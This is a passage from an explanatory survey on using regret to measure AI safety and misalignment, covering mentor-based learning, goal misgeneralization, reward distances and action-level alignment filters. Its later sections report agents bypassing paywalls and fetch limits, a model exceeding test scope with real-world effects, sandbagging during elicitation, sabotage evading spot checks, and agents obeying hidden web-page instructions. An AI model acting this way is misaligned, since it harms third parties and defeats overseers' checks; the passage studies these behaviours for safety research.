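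A limit on total regret guarantees less about future rounds when the agent has lost less so far. Suppose the limit after $t$ rounds is $\sqrt t$, and training lasts a million rounds. An agent that has already lost the full 1,000 points can lose only about half a point more in the next 1,000 rounds, while an agent that made no mistakes in training could fail in all 1,000.

Christiano agreed, and thought trainers could not feasibly make an agent use up its allowance during training, because they would need to know the exact limit and find every mistake the agent could make. But he wanted to apply the guarantee to testing whether another model is safe, which developers can do repeatedly. If a tenth of the tests go wrong, the developers can run more, and even a thousand failures in a row are tolerable if they can make 1,001 attempts.

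This doesn't help with errors after deployment, when human feedback may be too slow to correct a fast agent. Christiano accepted that regret that had not appeared earlier could appear then, as it could for any machine-learning system, but he was fairly optimistic that agents could learn enough from people before deployment. He considered it a harder problem if a model fails by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. Later rounds of learning would then not bring average regret back down.

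### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, put the risk of disaster into the definition of regret. In each round, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and takes an action $y_t$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, if none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is then the probability of getting through all the rounds. The comparator is a mentor with a fixed policy $\pi^m$, such as a doctor who supervises an AI system:

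$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\bigl(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\bigr)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

Suppose the mentor is always safe, and two agents act for 100 rounds. One takes a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in every round. The other is safe for 99 rounds and is certain to cause a catastrophe in the last. If we add the payoffs, each agent scores 99 and the mentor scores 100, so each agent has a regret of 1. If we multiply them, the first agent has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and the second has none, so their regrets are 0.63 and 1.

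The next table shows what happens over 10,000 rounds with the same mentor.

| Risk in each round | Regret if we add payoffs | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

For the agent to be safe, its total regret has to go to zero, not just its average per round. A total regret of 100 after $T = 10{,}000$ rounds is $\sqrt T$, which would normally count as a success, but an agent with that much regret is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

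The product form has its own weakness when the mentor is careless. A mentor who takes a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in each of 1,000 rounds has a 0.004 per cent chance of avoiding it throughout, so no agent can have a regret above about 0.00004, however reckless it is. Plaut and colleagues reply that nobody should deploy AI in a high-stakes role without a mentor who is almost always safe. A later version of the model compares the logarithms of the two products instead. An agent that takes a 2 per cent risk per round has a regret of about 10 against the careless mentor, so this measure still distinguishes the agent from the mentor.

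### What asking for help can achieve

The agent in this model never sees its payoffs, because in reality people observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It can learn only by asking the mentor, who shows it the right action for the current situation, or at least the action the mentor would take. The agent should become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking in a shrinking share of rounds.

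The agent can learn from the mentor's past answers only if it can transfer them to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization": using the mentor's answer from a situation at distance $d$, instead of the mentor's answer for the current one, changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L\cdot d$, for some constant $L$. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot.

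Even with this assumption, the first result is negative. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question goes to zero, the agent's worst-case regret goes to 1, so it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another.

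Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and $L$ is 1. At least nine tenths of the sections never get a question, and the agent guesses wrongly in about half of those. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000. Unlike the world in which the first action decides everything, this one has no single fatal choice.

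The second result is positive, but it requires a mentor whose policy belongs to a known, learnable class. The mentor in the proof can choose a different action in every section, so no pattern connects the answers. By contrast, a doctor who operates whenever a spot is larger than some fixed cutoff is easy to learn from, because each answer narrows the range of possible cutoffs. The formal conditions limit how many arbitrary patterns the class can reproduce. For some classes, including cutoff rules like the doctor's, they also require some randomness in the situations, so that an opponent can't choose each one exactly.

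In outline, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run Hedge on the candidate policies, and ask the mentor at random in a small share of rounds to update the weights.
2. When a new situation arrives, let Hedge propose an action.
3. Find the most similar earlier situation in which the agent asked for help and the mentor took that action.
4. If even that situation is too different, ask the mentor. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

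Hedge limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the similarity check limits how much regret each departure can add. Total regret is at most the product of these two limits.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a more general version of this argument. For the doctor who looks only at size, with $L=1$ and constant factors left out, their bounds give these rough figures:

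| Rounds | Share with questions | Wrong actions | Largest risk from each | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3% | 330 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.33 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1% | 21,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.02 |

The longer run has lower total regret, even though the agent makes more mistakes in it. Regret doesn't fall as a run goes on, because the agent can't take back a risk it has already taken. An agent that expects to act for longer therefore has to use a stricter similarity check from the start.

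The figures get much worse when a situation has more than one relevant feature. With $n$ features, both total regret and the share of rounds with questions shrink roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. For ten features, that expression takes about $10^{44}$ rounds to fall to 1 per cent. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

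### Reward in a world without resets

An agent can avoid catastrophe by being useless, so the 2025 paper also considers an agent that has to earn reward. Its actions can have permanent effects, and nobody resets the world. If $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the agent's states and actions, and $s_t^m$ are the states the mentor would have reached from the same start, regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\bigl(s_t^m,\pi^m(s_t^m)\bigr)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

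Regret against a mentor is a form of policy regret with the mentor as the comparator. In the two-door example from the first section, if the mentor opens the door to steady reward and the agent opens the door to the trap, the agent's regret grows with every step. Plaut and colleagues reject measures that compare the mentor and the agent only in the states the agent reaches, because a trapped agent would then count as successful. Deviation regret also counts a trapped agent as successful.

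A single wrong turn can lose the agent all the reward in the remaining rounds. If the agent's total chance of a wrong turn were 10 per cent for any $T$, its expected loss could be a tenth of the mentor's total reward, so its regret would grow in proportion to $T$. Even a slowly growing total risk is therefore unacceptable. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret in reward is at most $T+1$ times the bound on regret in the catastrophe model with payoffs added rather than multiplied. Regret in the catastrophe model therefore has to shrink towards zero for regret in reward to grow more slowly than $T$.

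The proof splits regret in reward into two parts, using the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states. The first part is the loss because the agent reaches worse states than the mentor would have reached, and the second is the loss because the agent chooses worse actions in those states than the mentor would. The first part can be up to $T$ times the catastrophe regret, while the second is no larger than the catastrophe regret.

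The same algorithm works for both problems because it never uses payoffs. A single run satisfies the catastrophe bound for every payoff function that fits the assumptions, including those chosen afterwards to track the chance of entering particular states. The result answers the 2024 paper's open question of whether an agent in such a world can have sublinear regret while asking a sublinear number of questions.

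### Delegating to a sane advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) also lets the agent hand decisions to a human advisor, but still measures regret against the optimal policy. The agent sees its rewards and has a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works. The advisor must be "sane", which means that they never take an action that permanently lowers the best long-run reward still available, and that they have at least some fixed probability of taking a nearly optimal action.

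Suppose a driver knows many safe routes worth 5 points per trip and takes the best route, worth 10, once in a hundred trips. The driver averages 5.05 points. An agent that copied the driver would have no regret against the driver, but would lose an average of 4.95 points per trip compared with the best route. Kosoy's agent eventually averages close to 10.

The agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and plans as if that hypothesis were true. It acts alone only if every hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the advisor might take the same action, which would make the action safe. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. This happens only when the hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so the advisor's choice helps to show which hypothesis is right. This limits the expected number of delegations.

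In the usual terms, total regret after $n$ steps grows no faster than $n^{3/4}$, so the average loss per step goes to zero even in a world with traps. The proof leaves out states that the agent can't reach from the start. In a comment on the post, Michael Cohen suggested that this limits the result to ergodic worlds, but it doesn't exclude traps, because an agent may be able to reach a trap from the start and then be unable to leave.

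The guarantees differ mainly in their assumptions. Plaut and colleagues note that the 2019 version of Kosoy's approach needs a finite number of states and hypotheses, and that its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. Their method handles infinitely many states, but is guaranteed only to match the mentor.

Kosoy also allows for corrupt states, in which the advisor and the reward are no longer reliable. The advisor must know how to avoid these states. Kosoy concedes that this requirement is unrealistic for people and rules out using AI to prevent catastrophes that people can't prevent alone.

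A later variant covers this case by adding dangerous states, where a catastrophe may happen at any step until somebody removes the danger. The advisor can make small mistakes in these states and doesn't have to know the full solution. For example, suppose only the right code of 40 binary digits removes the danger, entering it takes 40 steps, and each step carries a risk of about 1 in 100 million. The advisor would recognise the right code, but can only search for it by typing and deleting digits at random, which takes on the order of a trillion steps. An agent with a short list of possible codes can type them in and let the advisor decide whether to confirm.

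As the code gets longer, with the other quantities adjusted to match, the advisor's chance of catastrophe goes to 1 and the agent's goes to 0. But the proven upper bound on the agent's chance shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$ for a code of $n$ digits. For 40 digits, the bound is about 0.4, ignoring a constant factor. The result also requires the right code to be on the agent's list.

### The mentor as a comparator

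When nobody knows the best action, an evaluator can still ask what a mentor would do and use that as the benchmark for regret. Asking is much easier than trying out an alternative that might be fatal. However, the answer reveals the mentor's choice but not its long-term value, so measuring regret in a world with lasting effects still takes a simulator or a separate trial.

The agent inherits the mentor's errors. If the mentor is a doctor who regularly misses a rare illness, an AI system that also misses it has no regret. In Plaut's model, the agent can't learn to do better, since it never sees payoffs and Hedge counts every departure from the mentor as a mistake. An agent that happened to be safer than the mentor would have negative regret, which could hide other errors, as early gains did with external regret.

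*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies agents that buy answers from experts. It measures regret against a stricter comparator, the best correction of each expert's answers within a fixed family of corrections. If an expert always estimates 10 per cent too high and the family includes scaling, an agent that copies the expert's estimates has regret, which it can avoid by learning to scale them down. But learning a correction takes evidence about the true answer, which is hard to get safely when an error would be catastrophic.

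When no mentor is available, an agent can instead abstain in situations that look unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, obtain sublinear regret with this approach when the situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The agent needs a safe way to abstain, which a car in fast traffic may not have.

Recognising unfamiliar situations is difficult in practice, whether the agent then asks for help or abstains. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests in a video game where the designers moved a coin from its usual place and the agent could hand control to a mentor. Several sophisticated detectors did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step, so an agent that wandered for a long time was more likely to get help. Plaut notes that this worked only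 because going to the wrong place did no harm.

Measuring regret against a mentor can reveal an agent that often departs from what the mentor would do, but is much less likely to reveal a single act of sabotage. If an evaluator checks 1 per cent of decisions at random, an agent that sabotages one of them has a 99 per cent chance of escaping the check. An agent could also lower its regret by making the mentor worse. The theorems assume that the mentor's policy is fixed, but a doctor who has relied on an AI system for years may get out of practice and start to approve its mistakes.

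A misaligned agent might also avoid asking for help when it should. Plaut accepts this objection and replies that the approach is meant for training, not for catching misaligned agents after deployment. Developers would design the agent to be uncertain about its objective so it has a reason to ask. That reason disappears if the agent becomes confident of the wrong objective.

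## Whether regret can tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill

An agent that is confident in the wrong goal should eventually perform badly on the right one. This suggests defining misalignment as high regret under the goal that the designers intended. An evaluator could apply this definition to a maze-running program or a language model without examining its internals. However, an agent can also have high regret because it lacks skill.

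*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest support for the definition. Its running example is a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has learned the proxy goal "go to the corner" scores almost as well as one that has learned "go to the cheese". Only a maze with the cheese somewhere else shows which goal the mouse has learned, and a corner-seeking mouse has high regret in such a maze.

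### Levels that reveal the goal

Let $R$ be the intended goal and $\tilde R$ the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training on it can never discourage a policy that is optimal for the proxy. A level is *C*-distinguishing, or revealing, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy scores more than $C$ below the best possible value under the intended goal.

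In a *proxy-distinguishing shift*, revealing levels make up a small share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the levels the agent meets after deployment. The other levels are non-distinguishing. The average value of policy $\pi$ over a distribution of levels $\Lambda$ is $V^R(\pi;\Lambda)$, and its average regret is $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

The first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximises the average score. Real training never finds the exact maximum, so suppose it stops at some policy within $\varepsilon$ of it. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, that policy could be one that is optimal for the proxy after deployment and satisfies

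$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}})-\varepsilon,\qquad G^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})>\beta C .$$

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy on every level. This policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each revealing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. Suppose 1 per cent of training levels are revealing, training stops within 2 per cent of the best score, every deployment level is revealing, and $C$ is 0.9. A mouse that ignores the cheese can then pass training and lose more than 0.9 per level in deployment. The theorem shows that this can happen, but whether it does happen depends on which of the two goals the mouse learns more easily.

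The second theorem is about minimax regret. If a policy's largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable, then

$$G^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\le\varepsilon$$

for every deployment distribution over the same family of levels. The proof is short. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy has no regret anywhere, and the smallest achievable maximum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, and therefore on any mixture of them. If the agent can't see everything, as in the T-shaped mazes where it had to toss a coin, the unavoidable regret weakens the guarantee.

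This guarantee holds whatever causes the agent's regret. Driving regret to zero on every level removes both incompetence and wrong goals, so a trainer who succeeds doesn't need to distinguish between them, but an evaluator who finds some remaining regret needs to work out whether it comes from incompetence, a wrong goal, or both.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both theorems in three small simulated worlds. They varied the share of revealing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten and tested each agent on 256 revealing levels. The table's last column gives the approximate share below which ordinary training, on levels drawn at random, produced agents that pursued the proxy.

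| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the usual training level has three keys and ten chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. The revealing levels have ten keys and three chests, and an agent that has learned to value keys wastes time collecting ones it will never use.

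The regret-based methods were Prioritised Level Replay and ACCEL, a version of it that also edits levels. In Cheese in the Corner, both worked when only 1 per cent of levels were revealing. Given the exact best score for every level, ACCEL worked in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. Its edits never turned an ordinary level into a revealing one, so it had to find a revealing level by chance before it could make similar ones. In a further test, where edits could create revealing levels, ACCEL succeeded even with none in the original training set.

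The exact scores came from a program that solved each maze, which is possible only in simple worlds. The more realistic versions estimated regret from the agent's best return so far, as MaxMC does. This was enough in the two cheese worlds, but in Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated scores did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce on the revealing levels, so an agent rarely gets a high return by luck. If an agent usually opens one chest out of three and has never opened more, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is two chests. The designer then does not favour that level, and ACCEL's greater freedom to build levels takes it further from such levels.

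Choosing levels by the lowest score instead of by regret would not be safe. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a trainer who maximises the worst score can also end up with an agent that pursues the proxy if the best possible score on some levels is low.

High regret on revealing levels could mean that the agents had the wrong goal or that they lacked skill. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also checked that the ordinarily trained agents scored well on the proxy in those levels. An agent that couldn't find its way round an unfamiliar maze would have missed both the cheese and the corner.

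### When the reward is uncertain on rare levels

The theorems and experiments assume that the reward is correct on the revealing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and concede that in practice a reward function may be wrong in these corner cases. The assumption is demanding because designers usually check a reward on common situations, where the intended goal and the proxy agree.

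Suppose the mouse's reward comes from a model fitted to people's judgements of ordinary mazes, where the cheese is in the corner. If that model rewards reaching the corner instead of the cheese, a regret-maximising designer will still pick mazes with the cheese elsewhere, but it will do so when the mouse goes for the cheese rather than the corner. Training will then correct the mouse for doing what people wanted.

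Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people's behaviour usually narrows the true reward only to a set of candidates. To say how much regret this ambiguity could cause, we need to measure how far apart two reward functions are.

#### STARC distances

Subtracting one reward function from another, entry by entry, gives a misleading answer. Doubling every reward changes all the entries but not which policy is better. If all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs hardly changes any entry but turns the ranking of policies upside down. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, therefore standardise reward functions before comparing them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use the following version:

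1. Take all the reward functions that differ from the original only in ways that can't affect the comparison of policies. One such change gives the agent a bonus for entering a room and takes it back, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. Another moves reward between the chance outcomes of an action without changing their average.
2. From these, pick the one with the smallest length, treating the rewards as coordinates. Call it $c(R)$.
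3. Divide $c(R)$ by its length, unless the length is zero.
4. Take half the straight-line distance between the results for the two reward functions.

When neither length is zero, the distance is

$$d(R,\tilde R)=\frac12\left\lVert \frac{c(R)}{\lVert c(R)\rVert}-\frac{c(\tilde R)}{\lVert c(\tilde R)\rVert}\right\rVert .$$

It is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in reverse order.

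Skalse and colleagues prove that distances of this type limit regret from both sides. Suppose somebody replaces policy $\pi_1$ with a policy $\pi_2$ that is at least as good under the learned reward $\tilde R$. The loss under the true reward $R$, as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst policies, is then at most

$$\frac{V^R(\pi_1)-V^R(\pi_2)}{\max_\pi V^R(\pi)-\min_\pi V^R(\pi)}\ \le\ U\,d(R,\tilde R).$$

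For some pair of policies, this fraction is also at least $L\,d(R,\tilde R)$. The positive constants $U$ and $L$ depend on the environment but not on the two rewards. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Any other measure with both properties agrees with this one up to constant factors.

#### The mouse with two candidate goals

Suppose a mouse repeatedly chooses between going to the cheese, going to the corner and staying put, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Because there is only one state, step 1 amounts to subtracting the average from each reward. For four learned rewards, the table gives the distance and the largest loss from switching to a policy that scores at least as well under the learned reward.

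| Learned reward for cheese, corner, staying | Distance from the true reward | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.87 | 1 |

In the second row, a mouse that always goes to the corner earns 0.2 under the learned reward, the same as a mouse that goes to the cheese a fifth of the time and otherwise stays put. Training could therefore replace the mouse that sometimes gets the cheese with one that never does. A fully trained mouse would still go to the cheese every time. The bound covers both partly and fully trained mice because developers usually stop training before they reach an optimum.

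Now suppose the designer knows only that the true reward lies in some set $\mathcal R$. If a policy $\tilde\pi$ is optimal for the learned reward, the upper bound applies to every candidate, so

$$\max_{R\in\mathcal R}\ \frac{\max_\pi V^R(\pi)-V^R(\tilde\pi)}{\max_\pi V^R(\pi)-\min_\pi V^R(\pi)}\ \le\ U\max_{R\in\mathcal R}d(R,\tilde R).$$

The designer can make this guarantee strongest by choosing the learned reward with the smallest maximum distance from the candidates. But if two candidates are a distance $D$ apart, every learned reward is at least $D/2$ from one of them. For that candidate, some change of policy that doesn't lower the return under the learned reward loses at least $LD/2$ of the range. More training on the learned reward can't remove this loss.

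The mouse's designer has two candidate reward functions, one that rewards only the cheese and one that rewards only the corner, and these are 0.87 apart. The best compromise rewards both equally and is 0.5 from each. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a regret of 0 under one candidate and 1 under the other. The reverse is true for a mouse that always goes to the corner, and a mouse that tosses a coin between them has a regret of 0.5 under both. So the evaluator can't tell which mouse is misaligned. Asking a person about a single maze where the cheese is not in the corner would show which candidate is right, which even a million judgements of ordinary mazes could not do.

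#### Distances in practice

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier measures. The distance is harder to estimate in a larger environment. In a simulated robot-arm task, one reward function ranked all policies exactly as the original did, so its true distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates still put five reward functions in the expected order, but an evaluator couldn't have used those estimates to certify that regret was low.

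The set of candidates may also leave out the true reward. An algorithm that infers a goal from behaviour needs a model of how people act on their goals. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that if this model is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future, the algorithm can't guarantee any bound below 0.5 on the distance between the learned reward and the true one. In the mouse's table, a distance of 0.5 was enough to lose everything. Some errors are harmless, such as misjudging how consistently people choose their favourite option, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

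### Incompetence and wrong goals

Even with the correct reward, high regret may result from incompetence. The collusion audit described earlier had this problem, since a seller with a poor pricing algorithm could fail it without colluding. Comparing the agent's scores on the intended goal and on a suspected proxy helps, but we also need to know how much of either score is accidental.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure for this purpose. They ask how well the hypothesis that an agent is pursuing a goal predicts its actions, at whatever level of competence fits best. Write $\pi_\beta$ for a policy that pursues the goal $R$ with consistency $\beta$, where 0 means acting at random and infinity means acting perfectly. If there are $N$ actions, the measure is

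$$\text{MEG}_R(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_t\left[\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac1N\right].$$

The measure is how much the best prediction of the agent's actions improves on random guessing, in average log probability. In one example, the cheese is on the left or the right, and a mouse goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69. Multiplying the reward by ten doesn't change these figures.

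Suppose the cheese and a dish are each placed on the left or the right at random, and getting the cheese is worth 1 point.

| Mouse | Regret for missing the cheese | Score for seeking the cheese | Score for seeking the dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to the dish 95% of the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0 |

The first two mice have the same regret, but only the second is competently pursuing a different goal. If the cheese were always on the dish, the last two columns would be identical, so this test also requires levels that are revealing.

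The evaluator also has to think of the right proxy. MacDermott and colleagues warn that an agent can score misleadingly low if it pursues something nobody thought to measure. Searching over a very broad class of goals makes scores misleadingly high, because any predictable behaviour is perfectly goal-directed towards itself. An agent can also score highly by consistently avoiding a goal, since a mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a version with a negative sign for this case. Their experiments use a grid of 40 squares, and calculating the measure may be impractical for much larger systems.

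#### The same skill with the right goal

Ideally, the comparator would be an agent with the same knowledge and skill but the intended goal. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case where we can calculate that agent's value. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8, or leave it closed and get nothing. Bob could decide for her. He knows more because he learns one of the amounts that the box doesn't contain. But he also values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability.

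| Who decides | Alice's average payoff | Regret against perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody who knows what is in the box | 3.67 | 0 |
| Bob, if he shared Alice's values | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Alice, who always opens the box | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Bob, with his own values | 1.92 | 1.75 |

Bob's regret of 1.75 therefore has two parts. He would have a regret of 1.33 even if he wanted exactly what Alice wants, because he doesn't know enough. The other 0.42 comes from the difference between his values and hers, and only this part is evidence of misalignment.

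With real systems, nobody can replace an agent's values and keep everything else the same. The nearest substitute is elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of an agent by improving its instructions, giving it better tools or briefly training it on the task. If $V^*$ is the best possible value, $V_{\text{elicited}}$ the best that the evaluator has got out of the agent and $V$ its usual performance, then

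$$V^*-V=(V^*-V_{\text{elicited}})+(V_{\text{elicited}}-V).$$

Suppose a coding agent normally fixes 40 per cent of the faults in a program, but fixes 70 per cent after training on a few examples. The second part of its regret is the difference, 30 percentage points, which an evaluator can calculate without knowing whether the best possible agent would fix 75 or 100 per cent. In a related comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues take the score of agents trained entirely on revealing levels as the highest anyone should expect, because some of their test levels are unsolvable.

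A gap between usual and elicited performance can have causes other than a wrong goal. The original instructions may have been unclear, or the extra training may have taught the agent something new. A small gap is weak evidence of good intentions, because an agent that deliberately hides an ability may keep hiding it during elicitation. Its failures would then count towards the first part of regret, as if it lacked the skill.

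### Agents that get round restrictions

So far, the misaligned agents have all done badly at their tasks. In some recent incidents, agents pursued the assigned task too single-mindedly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and others in which they used link-shortening services to get past limits on the tool that fetched web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

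A more serious case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its testers asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

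Anthropic had already assessed other incidents, in which its models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. It called the models' actions misaligned, although the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". It distinguishes such behaviour from cases where a model acts on its own motivation against the user's instructions, such as by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. Looking for a proxy goal could help to detect these cases. It would find nothing in behaviour like that in the tests, where the agent pursues the user's goal and has the skill to achieve it.

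Suppose a user asks an agent for data worth 10 points, which a website sells for 2 points. The table compares the agent's regret under two reward functions. One counts only the value of the data and the price paid for it, and the other also deducts 20 points for bypassing the payment page.

| What the agent does | Regret without the penalty | Regret with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the user's permission and pays | 2 | 0 |
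| Reports that the data costs money and stops | 10 | 8 |
| Spends a point looking for a free copy and fails | 11 | 9 |
| Gets round the payment page | 0 | 18 |

Without the penalty, only the agent that breaks the rule has no regret. Adding the penalty makes regret rank the agents sensibly, but someone first has to think of the rule and decide how much breaking it matters. This again assumes that the reward is correct on rare levels. Even with the penalty, averaging can hide a rare violation.

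An evaluator can instead keep the reward that counts only the task, but compare the agent only with policies that respect the restriction. The best permitted policy earns 8 points, so the agent that gets round the payment page has a regret of −2. This negative regret proves that the agent did something that wasn't permitted, since no permitted policy could have earned as much on average. The test needs an upper limit on what permitted behaviour can achieve, which is hard to establish for open-ended tasks. It also misses an agent that breaks the rules and still does badly.

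#### Judging single actions

Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, define alignment without using a score at all. They study agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. An action is aligned if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent takes it to serve the user's instruction, and not some other instruction, such as one hidden in a web page.
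2. It has no unauthorised or undesired consequences.
3. It can reasonably count as a direct or indirect contribution to the task.

Ning and colleagues state that "alignment does not require optimality". An inefficient or unsuccessful action can be aligned if it is a genuine attempt to help. By this definition, the first three agents in the table are aligned, although their regrets differ greatly, and the fourth violates the second condition.

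People seem able to apply the definition consistently. Three annotators labelled 2,264 actions from 558 runs as aligned or as one of three kinds of misaligned action, and their agreement was 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Of the 1,000 actions they found to be misaligned, 562 followed a malicious instruction the agent had come across, 210 were harmful mistakes, and 228 were harmless but irrelevant to the task. Many of the mistakes were artificial, because Ning and colleagues had inserted unwanted subgoals into normal runs to get enough examples, so the figures don't show how often agents misbehave of their own accord.

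Ning and colleagues also built a filter, DeAction, that checks each action before the agent carries it out. A language model first approves the obviously necessary actions, then examines the rest for hidden instructions and likely consequences. If an action is rejected, the agent receives the reason and can try again. With GPT-5.1 Thinking as the checker, DeAction caught 77 per cent of the misaligned actions, and 90 per cent of its warnings were correct.

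The second figure would be much lower in ordinary use. Nearly half the actions in this collection are misaligned, and DeAction wrongly rejected about 7 per cent of the aligned ones. If only one action in a thousand were misaligned, the same error rates would produce about 6,800 false alarms and 77 correct warnings in 100,000 actions. False alarms are tolerable if the agent can explain its action or try another way, but not if each one needs a person's attention. A filter for a narrower set of actions could respond more drastically. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that detects attempts to escape a test environment, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

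Judging actions one at a time can also miss an agent that sabotages a project through a series of steps that each look like a reasonable contribution, or one that holds back by always choosing the slower of two acceptable methods. By design, the definition doesn't penalize inefficiency, so it can't detect an agent that is inefficient on purpose. Comparing the agent's usual and elicited performance is more likely to reveal this.

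### Comparison with having no agent

Someone deciding whether to use an agent may care less about its goals than about whether they would do better without it. The comparator is then the person's own behaviour. In the box example, Bob earns Alice 1.92 on average and she would earn 2 by herself, so her regret for relying on him is 0.08. His different values reduce her earnings slightly more than his extra knowledge raises them. If he overrated or underrated opening the box by a little less, he could be worth using even though he would still be misaligned.

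This comparison doesn't require knowing the optimum, which cancels out when Alice and Bob face the same choices. A company could make the comparison by giving an assistant to a random half of its staff.

An agent may also have access to opportunities that the person lacks. In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can reach three kinds of box and earns an average of 0.67 per box. Bob can reach two more kinds, both good, and averages 1.90. Even if Bob kept one point per box for himself, Alice would average 0.90, which is more than she earns alone. Greater reach can also do harm, because an AI system may be able to manipulate people in ways its user could not, and it may get into situations where much more is at stake.

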